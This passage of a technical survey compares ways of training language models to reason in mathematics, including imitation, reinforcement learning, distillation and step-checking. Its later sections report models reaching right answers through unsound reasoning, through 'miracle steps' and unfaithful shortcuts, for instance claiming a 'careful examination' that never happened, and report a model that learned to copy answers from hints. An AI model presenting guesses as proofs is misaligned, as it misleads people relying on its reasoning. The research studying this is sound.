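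Sampling and rewarding a model's own attempts pushes it towards the nearer solution, but over a long run the model can drift beyond that solution. The calculation also covers only the training problem, so only experiments can show whether a small change there leaves other abilities intact. Ren and colleagues caution that many experiments on forgetting start from models already trained as assistants, which makes the cause of any loss harder to identify. Matsutani and colleagues mention that failed attempts in the training data may also help a model retain what it knew.

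DeepSeek's results give some idea of how a very long reinforcement learning run affects general knowledge. The score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, rose from 87.1% before the run (DeepSeek-V3-Base) to 88.8% after it (R1-Zero). The score on DROP, a reading test, stayed at about 89%, and the score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam set, rose from 90.1% to 92.8%. There was no imitation run to compare this with.

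The pass@k results also count as forgetting, because Yue and colleagues' model stopped solving four AIME problems that it could previously solve. Reinforcement learning may preserve a model's general skills better than imitation does, but it can make the model lose its rarer solutions.

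## Combining imitation with the model's own attempts

Developers usually use imitation first and reinforcement learning second, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Other methods combine the two more closely, by having a teacher score the student's own attempts or by using expert solutions as hints.

### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built R1 to fix R1-Zero's reasoning traces, which were hard to read and mixed languages. It started again from the same base model and alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each stage, including IFEval scores for following instructions.

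| Stage | Training | What it repaired | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | reinforcement learning only | | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| 1 | SFT on a few thousand readable traces | unreadable, mixed-language traces | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| 2 | RLVR, with a bonus for keeping to one language | reasoning accuracy | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | SFT of the base model on about 600,000 reasoning traces and 200,000 other examples | weak writing and general skills | 78.1% | 78.1% |
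| 4 | reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | unhelpful or harmful answers | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The traces for the first stage came largely from R1-Zero, and people and another model rewrote them for readability. After this stage, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of traces. Reinforcement learning in the second stage recovered most of that loss. The third stage was mostly rejection sampling, since its reasoning traces were successful attempts by the stage 2 model. In the last stage, checking programs still rewarded correct answers, and other models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

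### How long to imitate

Longer supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives reinforcement learning a better starting point but may leave less room for improvement. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's scores during reinforcement learning to estimate the ceiling that the curve approaches. This ceiling is the score after SFT plus the most that reinforcement learning could add.

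Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 R1 traces and tracked its loss on 199 held-out traces. When they switched to reinforcement learning early, the estimated ceiling on its average score across their mathematics tests was 80.7 points. When they waited until the held-out loss had levelled off, it was 84.0. Waiting took ten times as much fine-tuning compute, so a developer with little compute might reasonably switch earlier. On a set of 102,000 easy problems, waiting too long lowered the ceiling, which fell quickly once the held-out loss had risen more than 10% above its minimum. They recommend starting reinforcement learning from a checkpoint whose held-out loss is within 2% of the minimum.

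In the same experiments, a small SFT dataset limited how much the model could improve later. SFT on a thousand traces from s1K reached 74.1 points with about a seventy-fifth of the compute the full set needed for the same score. But the small set took the model no further, while the full set took it to 77.3. Reinforcement learning could then add 7.3 points on average after the full set and 4.9 after the small one. Across datasets, a lower minimum held-out loss went with a higher ceiling on the score after reinforcement learning (a correlation of −0.92), so a developer can compare datasets without running reinforcement learning on each. The ceilings are extrapolations, but the measured scores of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, followed the same pattern.

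### Why the best imitator may be a poor starting point

Suppose one checkpoint solves half the training problems every time and the rest never, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first scores higher, 50% against 40%. But GRPO can't improve the first checkpoint, because its attempts at any given problem are either all right or all wrong, while it can improve the second on almost every problem.

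Real checkpoints show milder versions of this. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO. In one series with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Models trained for eight passes over the same examples did better after SFT than models trained for two, but worse after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest traces also gave misleadingly good SFT scores, because such traces are easy to learn but prepare a model less well for reinforcement learning. Ren, Wang and colleagues' success with eight passes is therefore a result about SFT alone, and their best model might not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

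Two other measurements predicted the final score better. One was again the loss on held-out traces. The other was pass@k at a large k, which reveals problems that the model solves only occasionally but could learn to solve reliably through reinforcement learning.

Choosing an SFT loss by the score after SFT can mislead in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* that the loss that gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base its best score on logic puzzles after SFT gave the worst score after reinforcement learning. They attribute this to parts of the teacher's traces that the student would never reach by itself. If the teacher often follows move A with moves B and C but the student almost never does, a student that learns to write A can't then continue as the teacher did.

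Their remedy, PEAR, multiplies the loss on each token by

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

where $T$ is the length of the trace and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. If the teacher gives B and C probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives each 0.1, the weight on A is 0.01/0.72, or about 0.014. So the student hardly trains on A at all. With the same data and the same reinforcement learning afterwards, PEAR raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 13.1% to 38.3% on the puzzles, the largest such gain. Multiplying ratios over a long trace is numerically unstable, so Zhang and colleagues cap the weights or compute them for blocks of tokens. The basic method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

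### Mixed methods and two software bugs

A developer can also merge imitation and reinforcement learning into one stage. LUFFY adds expert traces to the model's own attempts in each GRPO group. HPT, by Lv and colleagues, trains the model to imitate an expert trace when every attempt at a problem fails and uses GRPO otherwise. SRFT adds the imitation and reinforcement learning losses together. Each method's developers reported better results than with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

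Much of that advantage came from faulty baselines, as Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) showed in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They found two bugs in software that several groups had used for ordinary SFT:

- To save memory, training programs split a batch into pieces, add up the gradients and then update the weights once. In some memory-saving settings of the DeepSpeed library, only the first piece's gradient reached the update. The rest of the batch had no effect.
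- OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 tokens and another 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece.

Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0, and an independent program gave 53.8. The first bug accounted for most of the difference. The mixed methods ran on other software without it, so it weakened only the baseline. In SRFT, the problem was instead a low learning rate and other settings, which lowered the SFT baseline by about 5.5 points.

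Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected sequence with the mixed methods on the same 46,000 problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | 55.6 | not tested |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 21.5 |
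| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 14.4 |

Even the version with 50 steps beat every mixed method on mathematics, and it used about half as much compute as LUFFY. The gap was largest for Llama, which started out weak at mathematics. After SFT, Llama's reward was already about 60% of the maximum when reinforcement learning started, whereas with LUFFY it never rose above 30%.

SRFT still did better on the science and general knowledge tests (62.5 against 59.9). Nobody in this comparison tried a mixed method on a model that had already gone through sound SFT. Ding and colleagues' own runs also favour SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.0 with reinforcement learning alone, 12.2 with the better of two mixed methods, and 68.7 with SFT and then reinforcement learning, though it had already reached 67.7 after SFT.

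### On-policy distillation

Like RLVR, on-policy distillation reduces exposure bias by training the student on its own text, but it returns a number for every token instead of one for the whole attempt. Agarwal and colleagues developed it for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), and each update has four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt.
2. The teacher reads the attempt in one forward pass and computes how probable each token was, given the student's text up to that point.
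3. A program subtracts the log-probability that the student gave each token from the one that the teacher gave it.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely.

Take the apples problem again. The student has written "two oranges cost" and is about to write a number. It gives the wrong number, 2, a probability of 0.6, because it tends to forget that there are two oranges. The teacher gives 2 a probability of 0.05. If the student writes 2, the signal for that token is

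$$\ln \frac{0.05}{0.6} \approx -2.5,$$

so training makes the 2 much less likely. If the student happens to write 4, to which it gave 0.3 and the teacher 0.9, the signal is ln 3, or about +1.1.

Averaged over the tokens the student might have written, the signal is the negative of a divergence. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, write the full loss as

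$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta} \Big[ \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big) \Big].$$

This is called the reverse KL divergence because the student comes first. SFT on a teacher's samples minimises the forward divergence, in which the teacher comes first. In the example, if all the other numbers together have probability 0.1 under the student and 0.05 under the teacher, divided among them in the same proportions, the reverse divergence at this position is 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 0.69, or about 1.23. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. With the teacher that splits its solutions evenly between algebra and geometry, a student that uses only algebra has a reverse divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward divergence.

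The student gets a signal for each token, so a 2,000-token attempt provides 2,000 signals, while RLVR provides one right-or-wrong verdict. It gets these signals even when every attempt fails, and the problems do not need checkable answers. The teacher adds little computation because it only processes text the student has already written. But the developer needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, and the basic method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

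Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-8B from the same distilled checkpoint, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. The model reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher, so distillation saves the most compute for a developer who already has one. Alibaba used on-policy distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models. In 2026, Xiaomi described using it to combine several specialist teachers in MiMo-V2-Flash, and Zhipu AI used it in GLM-5 to restore skills that later training stages had weakened.

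Training takes even less compute if the student writes its attempts only once. In this offline version, a fixed checkpoint writes all the attempts, the teacher scores them, and training reuses the stored scores, although the attempts become slightly off-policy as the student changes. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, Ai and colleagues report 65.4% on AIME 2024 for the online version and 66.4% for an offline one. Their own offline method, which gives different weights to attempts at problems that the teacher failed, reached 69.1% in about 22 GPU-hours, compared with 36 to 48 for the online methods.

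On-policy distillation does not fully prevent overreaching steps, because the teacher's probability reflects what the teacher can work out in one pass. Suppose the student guesses the price of an apple without any calculation and gives the right number a probability of 0.2. A teacher that can calculate the price in one pass might give the right number 0.95, and the signal would be about +1.6. Training would then reward a guess, much as SFT does, although the student must first produce the number itself.

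### When the student's text is already wrong

The teacher scores each token as a continuation of the student's text, including any mistakes. A strong model may solve a problem easily on its own but be unable to correctly finish someone else's flawed attempt. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, had a teacher finish solutions that a student had begun. The teacher was substantially less accurate than when it worked alone, even if the student had written only a little. Its scores for the tokens after a mistake may therefore mislead the student.

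Researchers proposed several remedies in 2026. FastOPD trains only on the early part of each attempt, before errors build up. TRD has the teacher rewrite the whole attempt. Relay-OPD lets the teacher take over for a few paragraphs when the teacher's most likely next token is a word such as "wait" and no such word is among the student's five most likely tokens. Ma and colleagues' Prep-OPD also uses these handovers but first trains the teacher with GRPO to continue the student's unfinished attempts. The teacher can't edit what the student wrote and is rewarded for reaching the right answer from there.

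The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had itself gone through further reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| GRPO | 30.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4% |
| TRD | 29.0% |
| FastOPD | 44.5% |
| Relay-OPD | 45.4% |
| Prep-OPD | 47.7% |

Training on only the early part of each attempt recovered most of the available improvement, which suggests that scores late in an attempt hurt training more than they help. TRD, which replaces all of the student's text, did worse than plain on-policy distillation. Preparing the teacher added 2.3 points over Relay-OPD, and the lead held in three repeated runs. The same prepared teacher also helped a smaller student whose attempts were not used to prepare it.

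Every handover adds text to the attempt that came from the teacher, not the student. In *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the attempt the teacher wrote. The student's best accuracy during training was 67.0% with no intervention, 68.5% at an intervention level of 15.6%, and 64.5% at 31.5%. Yet the attempts became steadily more accurate as the teacher wrote more, so the most accurate attempts weren't the best to learn from. With heavy intervention, however, the student kept more of its peak accuracy as training went on. Harder problems needed longer interventions to get most of the gain, about 8,000 tokens on AIME compared with 3,000 on MATH.

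Wang and colleagues therefore made the handovers depend on how much the two models disagree. At the end of each paragraph, their method, MAESTRO, compares the tokens that each model considered most likely. If the difference is large, the teacher takes over, and it writes more paragraphs when the difference is larger. The 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 47.1% with MAESTRO and 45.2% with Relay-OPD.

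### When the teacher is the same model

Self-distillation needs no stronger model. A developer runs two copies of the student. The first gets only the problem and writes an attempt. The second also gets extra information, such as the correct answer, a worked solution or the error message from a failed program, and scores the tokens in the first copy's attempt. Because the second copy only scores, the student never has to imitate steps written by a model that was given the answer, as it does in STaR's rationalization.

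The scores can still reflect the informed copy's access to the answer, which makes it unlikely to write "wait" or try a second approach. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.3 and the informed copy gives it 0.02, the signal is −2.7, and the student learns to stop checking. It may therefore lose a habit it needs when it works without the answer.

In *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that SDPO, a self-distillation method designed for detailed feedback, fell below the baseline when they used it to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics. They think this is probably because a mathematics checker marks answers only as right or wrong, whereas a failed program produces error messages that the informed copy can use. Their experiment did not test whether hindsight also contributed.

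Their alternative shows the informed copy some of the student's other attempts at the same problem, normally two that succeeded and one that failed. This method beat SDPO in mathematics and programming. They also tested the scores directly by checking whether the informed copy rated the student's right attempts above its wrong ones. Asking the copy to solve the problem would have been a poor test, because it could repeat an answer it had seen. Two successes and one failure gave the most accurate ratings. But there are successful attempts to show only if the student already solves the problem sometimes.

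### Expert solutions as partial help

On problems that the student never solves, an expert solution can still help without becoming the text to imitate. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, cut each solution into steps. The model receives the problem and the expert's steps so far, thinks in its own words, and then writes the next step. The reward is how closely that step matches the expert's,

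$$R = \frac{2M}{|S_1| + |S_2|},$$

where $|S_1|$ and $|S_2|$ are the lengths of the two steps and $M$ is the total length of the passages they share. The private thinking does not affect the reward, so the model is free to take smaller steps there than the expert wrote down. GRPO then compares several versions of the step, and some will usually score better than others even if none is perfect.

The measure is crude and can score a wrong step higher than a correct one. If the expert wrote "13 - 4 = 9" and the program compares characters, the wrong step "13 - 2 = 11" shares 8 characters with it and gets 0.76. The correct step "9 = 13 - 4" shares only one run of 6 characters and gets 0.60. Such errors probably matter less in long steps, where a different approach changes most of the words.

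Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1. Its average on four sets of competition problems was 24.6% before training, 16.6% after SFT on the full traces, 24.5% after RLVR and 27.6% with the new method. Adding RLVR afterwards brought it to 28.3%. Rewarding the similarity of the whole solution gave 25.9%, so dividing it into steps accounts for part of the gain. Ding and colleagues reached 74.1 with s1K-1.1 on their own, easier tests, so SFT on such a small set doesn't always lower scores. They started from a base model rather than one already trained as an assistant.

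Two methods from 2026 adjust the amount of expert help to each problem. The first, RASFT, comes from Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *RASFT*. The student tries a problem several times, and its correct attempts join the expert's trace as training text. The weight on the expert's trace is

$$W = W_{\min} + (1-\zeta)(W_{\max} - W_{\min}),$$

where $\zeta$ is the student's success rate. Take weights from 0.5 to 2 for the expert and 1 for each correct attempt. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the expert's trace gets 64% of the total weight. If six succeed, it gets 13%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 27.7 on six mathematics tests with RASFT and 13.5 with ordinary SFT. Most of that difference comes from a component that Miao and colleagues took over from Wu, Zhou and colleagues, the multiplication of each token's loss by its probability, which alone gave 24.2. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RASFT's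 lead over that simpler method was only 0.3 points.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the expert's solution only as a hint. The model first tries each problem alone. If every attempt fails, the next pass through the data reveals the first part of the solution, and each further failure reveals another part. Each success hides one part again. When an attempt with a hint earns a higher reward than all the unaided ones, the model trains on that attempt as if the prompt had contained only the original problem.

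Hints make successes much easier to find. If the model succeeds 1% of the time alone and 20% of the time with a hint, four attempts of each kind will include at least one success 61% of the time, compared with 8% for eight unaided attempts. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8 on four mathematics tests after training with hints and 19.7 after GRPO.

When Phan and colleagues always showed the model the full solution, it quickly learned to copy the answer in a few tokens, and in a simulation its accuracy fell to chance when the solution was removed. Revealing the solution gradually makes copying less likely, because the answer normally comes last. But the check on hinted attempts still depends only on the reward, so a trace that uses the hint to skip work can get into the training data, as in rationalization.

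### Which method fits

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice as starting with SFT when good expert data are available, then using reinforcement learning if there is a reliable reward. The evidence from mathematics supports this as the default. The other methods are most useful when either good expert data or a reliable reward is missing.

| Method | Access to a teacher or expert | Checkable answers | Initial success rate |
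|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on traces | written traces | not needed | can be zero |
| RLVR alone | none | needed | above zero on many problems |
| SFT, then RLVR | written traces | needed for the second stage | can be zero before SFT |
| On-policy distillation | the teacher's token probabilities | not needed | can be low, if the teacher can follow the attempts |
| Self-distillation | none, but an answer, solution or detailed feedback | usually needed | above zero if its own successes are the hints |
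| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | traces that divide into clear steps | not needed during training | can be near zero, if the model follows the format |
| RASFT | written traces | needed | any; the expert's weight adjusts |
| Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization | reference solutions | needed | can be near zero alone, but above zero with hints |

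## Checking whether the steps are right

Here is a wrong solution to the apples problem: 2 × 2 = 5; 13 − 5 = 9; 9 / 3 = 3. The first step makes the oranges a dollar too expensive and the second subtracts a dollar too little, so the errors cancel and the answer is right. Rejection sampling would keep this solution as training text, and RLVR would reward it.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Four annotators examined competition problems the model had answered correctly and sorted the faults in its reasoning into six kinds.

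| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Operation used without checking that it applies | dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| General rule from a few cases | testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
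| Unproved assumption | assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults might be forgivable, but a miracle step is more serious because it is an overreaching step that happens to reach the right result. To see how the model could do this, Mang and colleagues had it answer without reasoning and collected the 64 answers it considered most probable. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. Sixty-four random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model remembers many answers from pretraining, though it may also work some out roughly in a single pass.

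Stronger models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning, but less often. On 32 problems where all of the small model's right answers relied on unsound reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems, since these 32 lend themselves to shortcuts.

### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of answer-based and step-based feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error is the share of correct answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step.

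To measure trace error, two people read each solution next to the reference solution and marked the first major mistake. The table gives their average, with a range in brackets. The low end counts only solutions where both people found a mistake, and the high end counts those where either did. Every method chose its answer from 96 attempts, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores solutions.

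| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (the model's own successes) | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT on human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| STaR | reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT on human solutions | reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT on human solutions | reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

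In the first two rows, the methods have almost the same answer accuracy, but the model trained on its own successes made far more mistakes in its steps. Multiplying the two rates together shows that it got both the answer and the steps right on about 61% of problems, compared with 69% after SFT. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, when he uses 6 a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer of 12.

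The wide ranges reflect how often two people disagreed, even about school arithmetic with the reference solution in front of them. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or makes the correct solution unreachable unless the step is undone. A miracle step, which leaps to a true result, does neither, so an annotator who followed the definition would not mark it as a major mistake.

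Human labels are also expensive. The largest well-known set, PRM800K, covers competition problems from the MATH dataset, and *StepWiser* (2025) calls such annotation generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets. Most researchers therefore look for automatic substitutes.

### Labels from models

A process reward model scores each step of a trace, and it needs labelled steps to learn from. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared labels from three sources:

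- people, through PRM800K;
- a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read each solution and checked every step;
- repeated continuation, in which a model completed the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer.

They trained process reward models of the same size, one on each set of labels, and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's success rates on solutions with and without a wrong step.

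| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Repeated continuation | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |

Continuation gave the best labels for school problems and by far the worst for olympiad problems, because it measures whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the error or reaches the answer by luck in 20% of its completions. At least one of eight completions will then succeed 83% of the time, and the wrong step will be labelled "correct". If a step is right but the rest of the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the step will be labelled "wrong". A miracle step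 passes easily because the model can easily continue from a correct result.

The same dependence on difficulty may explain an odd finding by Uesato and colleagues. Their reward model was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. The researchers suggest that spotting a wrong step in a GSM8K solution is easier for a model than computing the answer. They warn against generalising from this result, and Zhang and colleagues' results on harder problems support that warning.

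Continuation also needs known answers and a lot of computation, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. A language-model judge needs neither, but *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could move a judge's ProcessBench score by 3 to 4 points. Some judges also ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch, which can confirm the answer but not the steps. Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping only solutions for which the judge and continuation agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels.

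Even the reward model trained on human labels found the first error in only 30% of faulty solutions on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A high score from such a model is therefore weak evidence that a solution to a hard problem is sound.

A common test of process reward models hides this weakness. Researchers have the reward model pick the best of eight solutions and count how often the chosen answer is right. The model trained on continuation labels averaged 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%, the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. A majority vote got 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests their scores mainly reflected the answer.

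### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. Fatigue and the wording of instructions do not affect its results, and it would reject 2 × 2 = 5 immediately. Tong and colleagues used such a check in their logic experiments to show that a model can give the right verdict with an invalid proof.

Those models wrote formal proofs, but traces in ordinary language must be translated before they can be formally checked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that turn written steps into formal statements and test whether they are consistent. The translation is then the weak point. The senseless solution that takes 2 dollars from five pieces of fruit becomes 5 − 2 = 3, which is true. The mistake is in what the numbers stand for, and a checker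 catches it only if the translation includes the units. A translator may also fill in a missing argument, which makes the formal proof complete even though the trace was not.

### Counting only sound solutions

Right answers with unsound reasoning matter most when researchers sample hundreds of attempts and count a problem as solved if at least one answer is right. Yue and colleagues used this measure, pass@k, to argue that RLVR teaches a model little that its base model could not already do. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the same formula but counts an attempt as a success only if it has a right answer and a sound trace. If 20 of 1,000 attempts have the right answer but only 5 of those are sound, pass@100 is 88% and CoT-Pass@100 is 41%.

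Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a model trained from it by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on AIME in ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. In one AIME solution, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and placed its centre away from the origin, although the problem put it at the origin, and still got the correct answer, 480.

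The new measure did not favour RLVR everywhere. The difference was small on MATH-500 and absent on Minerva, a set with many physics problems. There was also no clear difference at large K between a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and the same model after further reinforcement learning in mathematics. Guessing can hardly explain why Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up on programming problems too. But Wen and colleagues tested other models on programming and found that reinforcement learning did raise pass@k, even at 1,024 attempts.

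They also offer a reason why rewards for answers can improve the steps. Let sound traces lead to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound ones with probability $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of sound traces. In a large GRPO group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for sound traces}, \qquad -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for unsound ones.}$$

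With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $p = 0.4$, these are +0.72 and −0.48, so training favours sound traces overall. But an unsound trace that reaches the right answer gets +0.92, the same as a sound one. If a shortcut, such as jumping to a remembered answer, reaches the right answer more often than the model's average attempt, training makes it more common.

Their own training run suggests that this happens. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question only about 70% of its correct answers had sound traces. GRPO can't correct the unsound traces when every answer in a group is right, because the group then gives no training signal. Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model solved about 58% of AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, but only 26.7% with reasoning that also passed a check.

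### How far to trust the judge

All the CoT-Pass@K results depend on a judge with 8 billion parameters, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. The judge read each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues report separate results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of unsound traces, and a model gives 20 right answers to a problem with unsound reasoning, the judge will accept at least one of them 64% of the time. Requiring three passes would cut that chance to a fraction of a percent if the readings were independent, but they aren't, because the same model rereading the same trace will tend to miss the same error.

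The judge could favour RLVR by rejecting sound solutions from the base model. Its instructions were to look for missing steps and incomplete justifications, so it might fail a solution that was sound but terse. Wen and colleagues checked by hand problems where the base model had a few right answers but the judge accepted none of its solutions, and they agreed with the rejections. That supports the claim that the base model was often guessing. The size of the gap between the models also depends on how many of the trained model's accepted solutions are sound, which is harder to check because its errors may be subtler.

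They also tested the traces without a judge, by fine-tuning the base model on traces from successive stages of the reinforcement learning run. Traces from later stages produced better students, even when the judge had found errors in them. This shows that the traces became more useful as training text, but not that their steps became more correct, because the experiments with damaged traces showed that students can learn a lot from traces with wrong steps.

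### Guesses presented as proofs

In a proof, a missing argument is an error even if the conclusion is true. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such gaps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest. They used 215 problems whose answers are difficult to guess and kept only solutions with the right answer. One model identified the steps the written argument depended on. Another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it made an obviously invalid deduction, whether it made the answer easier to reach, and whether the solution ever admitted the problem. A person then reviewed every solution that Claude had flagged.

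They call what they found "unfaithful illogical shortcuts". One problem from 2024 is to find the positive whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried one combination, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the solution never examines the constraints.

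The table shows the share of right answers that had a confirmed shortcut and the share that a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged in a second run.

| Model | Confirmed by a person | Flagged by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 4% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1% | 10% |
| Qwen 72B | 20% | 43% |
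| QwQ-32B-Preview | 1% | 17% |

(For the two Qwen models, Arcuschin and colleagues print confirmed rates of 8.7% and 2.4%, which seem to use each other's totals. The table uses their counts, 10 of 51 and 1 of 115.)

Both judges found that the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary one in all three pairs. The actual rates are much less certain. The second judge's figures appear to be from before any human review, which would explain part of the increase. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of individual steps, but nearly all steps are unobjectionable, so the judges could agree on those and still disagree about most of the suspicious ones.

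Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged its own solutions in a separate conversation. It flagged a step in all 13 solutions with confirmed shortcuts, but also in 40 of the other 56 correct solutions, so it may have caught the shortcuts more by being strict than by recognising them.

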